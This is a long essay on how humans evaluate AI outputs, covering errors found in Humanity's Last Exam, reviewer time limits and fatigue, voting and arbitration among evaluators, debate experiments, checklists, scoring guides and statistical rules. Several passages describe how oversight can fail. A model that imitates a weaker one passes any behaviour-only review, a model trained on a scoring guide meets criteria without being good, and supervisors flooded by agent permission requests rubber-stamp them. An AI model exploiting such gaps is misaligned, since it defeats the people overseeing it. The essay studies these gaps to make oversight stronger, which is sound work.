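In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers. FutureHouse used both human experts and its own search agent,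 so it had some interest in the agent finding errors.

The makers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a revision of their paper, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert makes a question disputed, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the counting rule. The makers also promised an updated edition, and in *Humanity's Last Exam Results* Scale AI announced payments to people who reported serious errors.

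A much larger check followed in 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions with outside specialists, AI models and a final panel of experts. They accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. It would be wrong to conclude that only 27% of the exam was sound, because many repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect anyone's score. The scores suggest how many repairs mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed and 10 points on the whole exam, which implies that such questions made up about a quarter of it. Six other models give similar results. (Since AI models helped with the checking, the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say.)

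Besides haste, the way the questions were selected contributed to the errors. The makers kept only questions that models got wrong, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. If just 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of them got through, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. Reviewers who see only what an automatic filter could not settle should expect a much higher error rate than in the original material, and they need more time for each item.

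More thorough reviewing would have been feasible. The first round took between 650 and 3,250 hours, with one to three reviews per question and three to five minutes per review. Spending another hour on each of the 2,500 questions finally chosen would have added 2,500 hours. No one repeated the original reviews with more time, so the number of errors that extra time would have caught is unknown.

Very short reviews are still common. *AgentHop* (2026), which tests how well AI agents answer questions about scientific papers, excluded 187 reviews from its timing figures because they took more than five minutes. It assumed that these reviewers had left the keyboard, but some may have been reading the paper.

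### Too few hours or too little knowledge

Extra time helps evaluators find some flaws but not others. One of the errors that Zhai and colleagues corrected was in a chemistry question that used the wrong molecular masses, so its equations had no solution. A chemist could find that error by redoing the arithmetic, which takes more patience than insight.

The other question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each word, and a target model accepts it with a probability equal to the target's probability for that word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The question was how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The official answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. In theory the ratio is exactly 1, so the target always accepts. Someone who knows the rule can see this in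 a minute, but without it they could spend an afternoon reading about hardware and become more convinced of the wrong answer.

More time would not have helped most of the outsiders who did badly on GPQA despite ample time and web access. An evaluator can't easily tell whether more time would help her, because she feels stuck either way. Testing her under two time limits can show whether it does.

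The team takes a set of outputs with planted flaws and sound outputs mixed in, and randomly gives half of them a limit of 20 minutes and the other half 40. If the evaluator catches a share a of the flaws at the short limit and b at the long one, the formula for the curve gives her ceiling as

K = a² ÷ (2a − b)

| | Caught in 20 minutes | Caught in 40 minutes | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
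| Evaluator A | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Evaluator B | 40% | 44% | 44% |

The two evaluators look identical at 20 minutes. Evaluator A needs more hours, while Evaluator B has already found nearly everything she can and needs training or a different assignment. The formula fails if b is at least twice a. This usually means the evaluator was still getting oriented at the short limit, and the team should lengthen both limits.

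With 50 flawed outputs at each time limit, a rise from 40% to 60% in the share an evaluator catches is only about twice its standard error. One person's result is therefore suggestive at best, and her estimated ceiling is even less certain. Pooling results from people with similar backgrounds is better. The team should also compare d′ at the two limits, because an evaluator with more time may just raise more objections, including to sound outputs.

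A short follow-up test can show what kind of knowledge the evaluator lacks. For each flaw she missed under the longer time limit, a colleague explains the relevant principle without mentioning the flaw, and she looks again for ten minutes. In the speculative decoding example, the colleague would explain the acceptance rule. If she then finds most of the flaws, a course could probably help her find more flaws than extra time alone does; otherwise, the work needs a specialist.

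### Long sessions and too many requests

Evaluators catch fewer errors in eight hours of reviewing in one day than in eight hours spread over a week. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was investigating why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Code reviewers seem to last longer, perhaps because reading code is more varied than watching a dial, but their effectiveness also drops after about an hour. Because most outputs are sound, a tired evaluator rarely comes across an error that might restore her attention.

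People who supervise AI agents are also interrupted constantly. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, a supervisor who spends 50 minutes on these requests has 15 seconds for each. Giving each one three minutes would take ten hours. If nearly every request is harmless, she will soon approve them without reading them, much as doctors learn to dismiss drug-safety alerts when most are irrelevant.

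The team should set the agent's permissions according to how much time the evaluator has, because telling her to concentrate is unlikely to work for long. With two hours a day and three minutes per request, she can review 40, so only about that many should reach her, preferably those that are risky or hard to undo. Fixed rules can allow or block the rest.

A record of how long each verdict took will show whether people are approving by habit. A 300-line change takes 90 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. Someone who approves it after two minutes would have had to read 9,000 lines an hour, so they probably didn't read it. The record should also keep very long reviews, since they may be the most careful ones or a sign that the evaluator lacked the expertise to judge the work.

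### Dividing the hours

For code review, the evidence supports sessions of about an hour, with about 200 lines per session and a proper break afterwards. Nobody has established an equivalent limit for reviewing research. An evaluator who needs two hours to understand a project can't usefully stop after one, so it seems sensible for her to spend the first session only on understanding it and to look for flaws after a break. She should review the most important outputs first, while she is fresh.

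An evaluator with a fixed number of hours can use the curve to decide when to move on to another change. The evaluator in the first table could spend 40 minutes on one change and catch 60% of its flaws, or spend 20 minutes on each of two changes and catch 40% of the flaws in each. If the changes are equally likely to be flawed, spending the second 20 minutes on the first change makes sense only if a flaw there would do more than twice as much damage as a flaw in the other. A third 20 minutes adds only 10 percentage points, so it makes sense only if the flaw would do more than four times as much damage.

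The same reasoning helps a team decide which outputs to review again. With the error rates used earlier, 0.8% of the outputs that an evaluator passed were still flawed. If another hour on each would reveal a quarter of those flaws, the team would find one flaw for every 500 hours. That is too long to spend finding a typing error in a help page, but worthwhile for a security hole in a payment system. The team should first recheck outputs whose verdicts were slow or implausibly quick, along with a small random sample of the rest to show what the other reviews are missing. The evaluator should use a different check the second time, such as running the code instead of rereading it, because repeating the same check is likely to miss the same flaws.

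An evaluator's feeling of certainty is a poor signal to stop, since doing research made the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues more confident even in wrong answers. She would do better to list the checks the output needs before she starts, and to stop when they are done or when two sessions in a row have turned up nothing new. If she still can't do some of the checks at that point, she should answer "I can't tell" and pass the output to someone who knows more.

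## Arranging evaluators in teams

An evaluator who has run out of useful checks can pass an output to a colleague. Several people can also judge the same output from the start. This takes more hours, and how much it helps depends mostly on whether they make different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of adding evaluators

If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With eleven such evaluators, the majority vote is right 92% of the time.

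Evaluators who judge the same output usually make related mistakes, because an argument that fools one of them will probably fool others. Suppose a fifth of outputs contain a persuasive error, and each evaluator is right 30% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest. Each is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven evaluators is right only 81% of the time overall, and it is right just 8% of the time on the persuasive errors, compared with 30% for one evaluator. A larger panel would not help, because it would get nearly all the ordinary outputs right and nearly all the persuasive ones wrong.

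Some teams average probabilities instead of counting votes. If n evaluators are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation ρ, their average is worth that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent evaluators.

| Evaluators | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

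Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are more useful than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Once a team has three or four people on a task, replacing one with somebody who makes different mistakes will usually help more than adding another of the same kind.

Averaging multiplies d′ by the square root of the number in the table. Three evaluators who each have a d′ of 1.37, with a correlation of 0.3, would together have a d′ of about 1.9.

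A team can estimate ρ from planted flaws. Say two evaluators each miss 30 flaws out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would miss about 9 of the same flaws. If they miss 18 of the same flaws, ρ is (0.18 − 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.43. The same calculation on sound outputs gives the correlation of their false alarms, which may be quite different.

### Second readers in medicine

Breast screening offers the largest body of evidence on second evaluators, because many European countries have two people read every mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in which neither radiologist saw the other's verdict. The clinics recalled a woman for more tests if either radiologist flagged her scan. The first radiologist found 616 cancers and the second found another 82,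 a gain of 13%. False alarms rose 23%, from 2,312 to 2,842.

Cancer was found in 866 of the women at the screening or before the next one, so the first reader caught 71% and missed 250. The second reader would have caught about 71% of those 250 if her mistakes had been unrelated to the first reader's, but she caught 33%. Some of the tumours were probably invisible at the time, and the others must have been hard for both readers to see.

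*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two readers in England agreed on whether to recall each of 401,682 women when neither knew the other's verdict. The counts allow a direct estimate of the correlation between readers' errors, which is about 0.8 for women with cancer and 0.5 to 0.6 for women without. The 0.8 figure is too high to apply to visible cancers because it includes tumours that nobody found until the next screening, about three years later. But even at a correlation of 0.55, two readers would be worth only about 1.3 independent ones.

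English breast screening clinics avoid many of the extra false alarms from a second reader by having someone else settle disagreements. *Double Reading Improves Breast Cancer Screening* (Radiology Monthly, 2019) reports Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' results for 805,206 women. The first reader flagged 4.76%, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%, but the clinics recalled only 4.08% after arbitration. They found 7,055 cancers, 627 of which only the second reader had spotted. Two readers and an arbiter therefore found more cancers than one reader would have, with fewer recalls.

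Arbitration also saves time. If two evaluators each catch 70% of flaws and wrongly flag 20% of sound outputs, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about a third of outputs. A third evaluator who reviews only those outputs gives the team the same verdicts as a majority vote of three, with about 2.3 reviews per output instead of 3.

### Choosing a voting rule

Majority vote is only one possible rule. A team of three evaluators who have these error rates and make unrelated mistakes could use any of the following rules.

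| The team rejects an output if | Flaws caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| anyone flags it | 97% | 49% |
| at least two flag it | 78% | 10% |
| all three flag it | 34% | 1% |

All three rules give a d′ of about 2, so the choice of rule mostly changes the team's cut-off for flagging a problem. For a possible security hole, it makes sense to recheck anything that even one person flags.

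Majority voting works badly when most people miss a flaw and the one who notices it varies from case to case. A study of visual search, quoted on MindBlog (2017), found that groups did better by averaging their members' confidence. If one reviewer is 95% sure that a program is flawed and four others put the chance at 30%, the average is 43%, compared with 30% if nobody had noticed the flaw. A majority vote would pass the program in both cases, but the higher average in the first is a reason to check it again.

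Pooling evaluators' judgments can also be less accurate than asking the best evaluator. In a 2016 study described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, following either the majority or the most confident doctor. Groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. Three evaluators who are right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time would be right 78% of the time by majority vote, which beats the best of them. If one were right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best evaluator alone.

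When a team knows each evaluator's accuracy p and their mistakes are unrelated, the best rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). An evaluator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so five of the weaker evaluators together could not outvote the stronger one. A team that has not measured its evaluators' accuracy should give every verdict equal weight. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, notes that pooled verdicts are more accurate than the average member's.

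The choice of second reader matters too. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of eight radiologists, the radiologists found 37 more cancers through second readings followed by a discussion of disagreements. Two breast imaging specialists had spotted 25 of them. In AI evaluation, a team could choose second reviewers by how many planted flaws they catch that the first reviewer missed.

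Groups can sometimes make up for a lack of specialists. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that pooling the diagnoses of as few as two people on online cases was more accurate than relying on one, and that accuracy kept improving up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists were even more accurate than single specialists on cases from the specialist's own field. But all these people had medical training, whereas the outsiders who scored 34% on GPQA knew too little for voting to make up for it.

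Evaluators often have to say what is wrong as well as whether something is wrong. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes one way to pool such answers and applies it to 1,333 cases. Each doctor ranks possible diagnoses. The first gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the group's answer is the diagnosis with the most points in total. Programmers could rank the possible causes of a failure in the same way.

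### Votes, discussion and assigned critics

Having evaluators vote independently keeps one person's mistakes from spreading to the others, but it also prevents them from combining what they know. One reviewer may know that a model's test questions resemble its training data, and another that the model failed a similar test last month. If these facts justify rejecting the result only when considered together, everyone will vote to accept it.

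Evaluators could pool their facts through discussion, but groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave the members of student groups different facts about candidates for office. Together the facts favoured one candidate, but the groups usually chose another, whom members had preferred based on their own partial information. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of 15 studies, reports that doctors diagnosed more accurately in groups when researchers prompted them to pool all their information before deciding.

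Discussion also makes people's errors more alike. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students estimated facts such as crime figures. When they saw each other's estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Forecasting teams did benefit from discussion, perhaps because they had weeks to find and share news.

Some people defer to a colleague who has already decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, measured this in 1.1 million English screenings. When the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had passed the scan, seeing the verdict made no difference. Most clinics either always or never hid the verdicts, so other differences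 between clinics may have contributed to the gap. The effect is fairly small, but whenever a reader defers, a disagreement that an arbiter should have settled stays hidden.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to let people share reasons without the social pressure. Participants give their estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary, and everyone revises, usually over two or more rounds. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of independent estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Delphi can still produce herding if the summary contains little besides the average, because participants then see what others think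 but not why.

A team can also appoint a critic who has to argue for rejection whatever she believes. This helps keep the team from agreeing too early, but her colleagues may discount objections they know she had to make. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. A team evaluating AI outputs can get around this problem by asking the critic for evidence that others can check, such as an input that makes the program fail, because they can then judge the objection without knowing whether she meant it.

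These methods work best if each evaluator first records a probability and the facts behind it without seeing anyone else's, and the coordinator then circulates the facts and reasons without names or the vote count. Everyone then gives a second probability in private. Keeping both sets of probabilities lets the team check later whether the exchange made the estimates more accurate or only more similar.

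### Splitting a judgment into parts

When an output is too long for one person, a team can give each evaluator a piece of it. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, published a test of an extreme version in 2020. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each person saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. They exposed some of the false claims by spotting an implausible step. However, they disagreed about individual steps so often that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

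Small error rates add up quickly when people judge steps separately. If each judge accepts a sound step 90% of the time, all five judges will accept a sound five-step argument only 59% of the time. Having three people vote on each step raises this to 87%, but takes fifteen judgments instead of five. Splitting an argument also hides flaws in how its steps fit together. An argument may use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one step and "will not cause harm" in the next, and people who each see only one step would have no reason to object.

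*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the work by field of expertise. A cardiologist who can't tell what a patient has may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. In the paper's scheme, each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different field. The team picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one from her field. If she says no, she has ruled out one option.

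An AI system that chose the ruled-out option is certainly wrong, but one that avoided it may be wrong too. If q is the share of ruled-out options that the system avoided, its accuracy is

(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

On questions with four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right 70% of the time (3 × 0.9 − 2). The team can therefore score the system without anyone knowing the right answer to most questions.

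Ruling out an option provides less information than a full reference answer, so the team needs more verdicts. Matching the precision of one reference answer takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A verdicts, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 4. In one of the researchers' tests, a model matched financial reports to 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time, so matching the precision of one reference answer took about 70 ruled-out options.

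On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated the model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% calculated from reference answers. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from the known answers, so their specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would, and with four options, an error of one percentage point in q shifts the estimated accuracy by three points. The method also measures only the system's overall accuracy, so the team can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

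It also requires a fixed list of options, though Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions can be put in this form. For example, engineers looking for a bug could each say whether it comes from their own component. This would probably fail for bugs that come from how two components interact, since both engineers could honestly say that their own part works.

### Debate before a lay judge

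Sometimes a decision-maker knows much less than her advisers. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers and she picks the more convincing one. Researchers at New York University tested this with human debaters to learn whether debates between AI systems could one day help people supervise those systems. Their results seem to conflict at first.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Each argument came with up to three short quotations. The writers worked separately and did not reply to each other. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. On the largest group of questions, adding the quotations raised their accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone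 to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%).

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team then added written rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. They picked 16 judges for their accuracy in a trial round and also let them decline to answer. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

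Debate did better a year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023). The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging. This time the judge could not read the story. She saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. She could ask questions, and after each round she could either end the debate or continue it for a small deduction from her score. In the comparison condition, she talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

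Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The single-adviser sessions began partway through the study, when the group of participants had changed somewhat, so the size of debate's advantage is uncertain.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and good quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether a second expert helps someone who otherwise depends entirely on one possibly dishonest expert. Both results are consistent with an opponent helping mainly by quoting evidence that a dishonest adviser leaves out. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a session with one adviser,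 the judge had failed to get key evidence from him.

The exchange may also matter. The earlier judges read finished texts, while the later ones could question a debater about a weak point and wait for the reply. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The studies differed in both comparison and format, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

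Debate makes most sense when a manager has to decide on a release and her experts disagree or have a stake in the outcome. She should ask each side for evidence she can verify and hear at least one reply before deciding. If the team has two trusted specialists, asking for their independent verdicts will probably work better than assigning them sides, because even after a debate the judges made mistakes on questions that the debaters could answer from the text.

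### What varied evaluators can notice together

A mathematical theory in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) supports the case for variety. It describes each evaluator by a partition, which sorts everything she might see into classes whose members look the same to her. Take four versions of an experiment: one is sound, one has a statistical error, one has a coding error, and one has both. A statistician who can't read code sorts them into two classes, according to whether they have the statistical error. A programmer who knows no statistics also sorts them into two classes, but by the coding error. Together they can tell all four versions apart.

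Mahran proves that adding an evaluator increases what a group can distinguish only if she can tell apart two things that look the same to every existing member. By this standard, a second statistician with the same training adds nothing. In practice she would help, because people overlook errors they are able to recognise, and the theory leaves out such lapses. Adding similar people reduces these lapses but does not expose errors that none of them would recognise.

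A majority vote can override the one member of a varied team who notices a flaw. For example, two programmers who miss a statistical error in an experiment will outvote the statistician who catches it. A team chosen for variety should therefore let any member pause approval of an output by naming a specific flaw, which someone qualified then checks. This catches flaws that only one member can see without rejecting half of the sound outputs, as happens when one unexplained objection is enough to reject an output.

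The theory also implies that a team will unanimously approve a flawed output if it looks sound to every member, and that this approval will be indistinguishable from a well-founded one. A model that perfectly imitates a weaker model would get past any group that judges only its behaviour, however varied the group. Mahran's results are theorems about idealised evaluators, and the paper leaves its predictions for others to test.

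A team can't list the errors that none of its members would recognise, but it can learn from those discovered later. For each flaw found in an output everyone had approved, the team can ask what knowledge would have revealed it. If catching several of these flaws required, say, knowledge of network security, the next evaluator it hires should be a security specialist, even if another candidate scores higher on the team's existing tests.

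## Decision aids that do not use AI

A team that can't hire a specialist can sometimes use one's knowledge in written form. For example, a security engineer can list what to look for in a code change so that colleagues can check for it without her. Checklists, scoring guides, statistical formulas, software tests and proof checkers are all decision aids of this sort. Unlike AI assistants, they apply fixed rules that a person can inspect. A formula that adds up five weighted scores qualifies even if a computer chose the weights, because anyone can read them and redo the sum, whereas nobody can find the reason for a language model's recommended verdict by reading its billions of weights.

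A checklist takes over very little of the evaluator's judgment, and a proof checker takes over most of it.

### Checklists

In the best-known study of a checklist, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item list in operating theatres at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after (*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*). Complications fell by about a third and deaths by almost half, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Ontario's hospitals then adopted surgical checklists across the province, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) looked for the same effect in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Their results, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*, cover 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations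 in each three-month period.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11% | 7% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the study was large enough to limit how big the effect on deaths could be. The drop in deaths has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 percentage points either way, so the checklist might have prevented up to about 18% of deaths, but nowhere near half.

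The first study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Urbach, quoted in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, attributed Ontario's result to the province requiring the checklist without winning over the people who had to use it. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted that staff were completing the list as often as hospitals reported.

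Later evidence on surgical checklists is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. The most favourable large study comes from Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, but the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so it may not account for the whole fall.

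A checklist should help evaluators most with omissions, since it lists what should be there. A checklist for experiments on AI models might include whether there is a comparison group and whether the model could tell that it was being tested. The items should require evidence, given the doubts about whether surgical teams in Ontario really used the checklists they reported using. For example, a reviewer could tick "tested on empty input" without running the test, so the item should require her to paste in the program's output, which she can't honestly do without running it.

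The best source of checklist items is the team's own record of flaws that reviewers missed but could have recognised. A checklist might make people search less for anything that isn't on it, much as Becker's students got better only at finding the letter they had practised on. A team can test this by planting some flaws that the list covers and some that it doesn't, then comparing catch rates with and without the list.

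### Scoring guides

A scoring guide replaces a vague question, such as "Is this a good medical answer?", with narrower ones. Two doctors may disagree on the vague question simply because one cares more about completeness and the other about tone. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, uses scoring guides on a large scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, writing criteria for judging the answers in 5,000 health conversations. An AI model normally applies these criteria, but people can too.

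Adding up points can hide a failure on the criterion that matters most. Suppose a scoring guide for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 10 points in total for several less important things. An answer that does all the less important things but never mentions the ambulance scores 50%, the same as one that says only "call an ambulance". HealthBench's results show a similar problem. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies. It is safer to make the most important criteria pass-or-fail and keep them out of the total.

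A team should also check whether people apply its guide in the same way. Cohen's kappa measures how far two evaluators' agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Say two doctors each mark 80% of the criteria as met, and they agree on 80% of the criteria. If they had marked at random at those rates, they would both have said "met" 64% of the time and "not met" 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion shows which ones need rewriting.

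Job interviews provide some evidence on whether a scoring guide also makes verdicts more accurate, because employers later learn how well the people they hired perform. In a 2022 reanalysis, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. In structured interviews, every candidate also gets the same questions, so the difference can't be attributed to the scoring guide alone.

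A guide's main weakness is that its writers can't foresee everything. A model trained against the guide will also produce answers that meet each criterion, whether or not they are good. Evaluators should therefore have a space to record problems that no criterion covers.

### Statistical rules

Once an evaluator has scored each criterion, someone has to combine the scores into a verdict. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a formula usually does this at least as well as an expert. Experts are good at noticing what matters, but unlike a formula, they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

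William Grove and colleagues compared the accuracy of formulas and experts in 2000 by combining 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts clearly beat them in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. The advantage seems smaller in everyday medical diagnosis, where simple prediction rules have rarely outperformed doctors. The rules and the doctors seem to differ mainly in their cut-off, which affects how many cases they miss, rather than in d′.

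The formula can be simple. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that giving every factor the same weight often works nearly as well as calculating the best weights, so a team doesn't need thousands of past cases to set them. It could give a code change one point each for being over 400 lines long, touching login or payment code, lacking new tests, and coming from a newly released model. Any change with two or more points would go to a second reviewer. After a few months, the team could check whether the flagged changes were the ones it had to undo.

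Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Tuesday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Evaluators of AI can expect many such exceptions, because new models fail in ways that formulas based on older models don't cover.

People tend to see too many cases as exceptions to a formula. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where someone overrules it. If the formula is right 80% of the time, the evaluator has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual, which is possible but difficult. A team should let people overrule the formula, require them to write down the unusual fact that makes the case an exception, and count how often they are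 right.

### A structured method that failed

Some structured procedures do not help. Intelligence analysts in the United States and Britain have long been officially encouraged to use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from looking only for evidence that supports her first idea.

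Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave analysts a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. One group had recently trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it, while others from the same cohort had no such training and used no set method. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less consistent with one another. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined how the same 50 analysts had reasoned and found that those using ACH were less likely to consider base rates (how common each possibility was to begin with).

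Dhami and colleagues point out that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) departs from the correct calculation when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others. For example, suppose a reviewer finds an unexplained network call in a suspicious code change. Of every 100 such changes, 5 are sabotage and 95 are careless, and the call appears in 80% of the sabotaged changes and 20% of the careless ones. An ACH table counts the call against carelessness, so sabotage comes out ahead. But the call would appear in 4 sabotaged changes and 19 careless ones, so the chance of sabotage is only 4 in 23, or about 17%.

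Other studies have also found that ACH doesn't help, so the case against it doesn't depend on one small experiment. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with evidence of varying reliability, like the evidence real analysts use, and again found no improvement. A 2019 study by Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the problem it was meant to fix. The forecasting tournament's training began by telling people to look up the base rate, which may explain why it worked and ACH did not.

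Simple arithmetic helped Mandel's analysts far more. The researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61%. A team can do this in a spreadsheet without training anyone.

### From tests to proofs

The aids so far help a person make a judgment. For some outputs, a person can instead write down exactly what a correct output must do and let a computer check it. A reviewer of a sorting program could generate 10,000 random lists, run the program on each, and have a script confirm that the result is in order and contains the same items. She doesn't need to read the program. But tests cover only the inputs tried, so the program may still fail on a list with a million items.

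A proof covers every input. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics. Computers do the checking because there are far too many steps for people to check.

The Kepler conjecture shows what decision aids can add to expert judgment. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with a long text and three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it, because they had no way to check every computer calculation. They were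 about the best evaluators anyone could have found, and more time would hardly have helped them.

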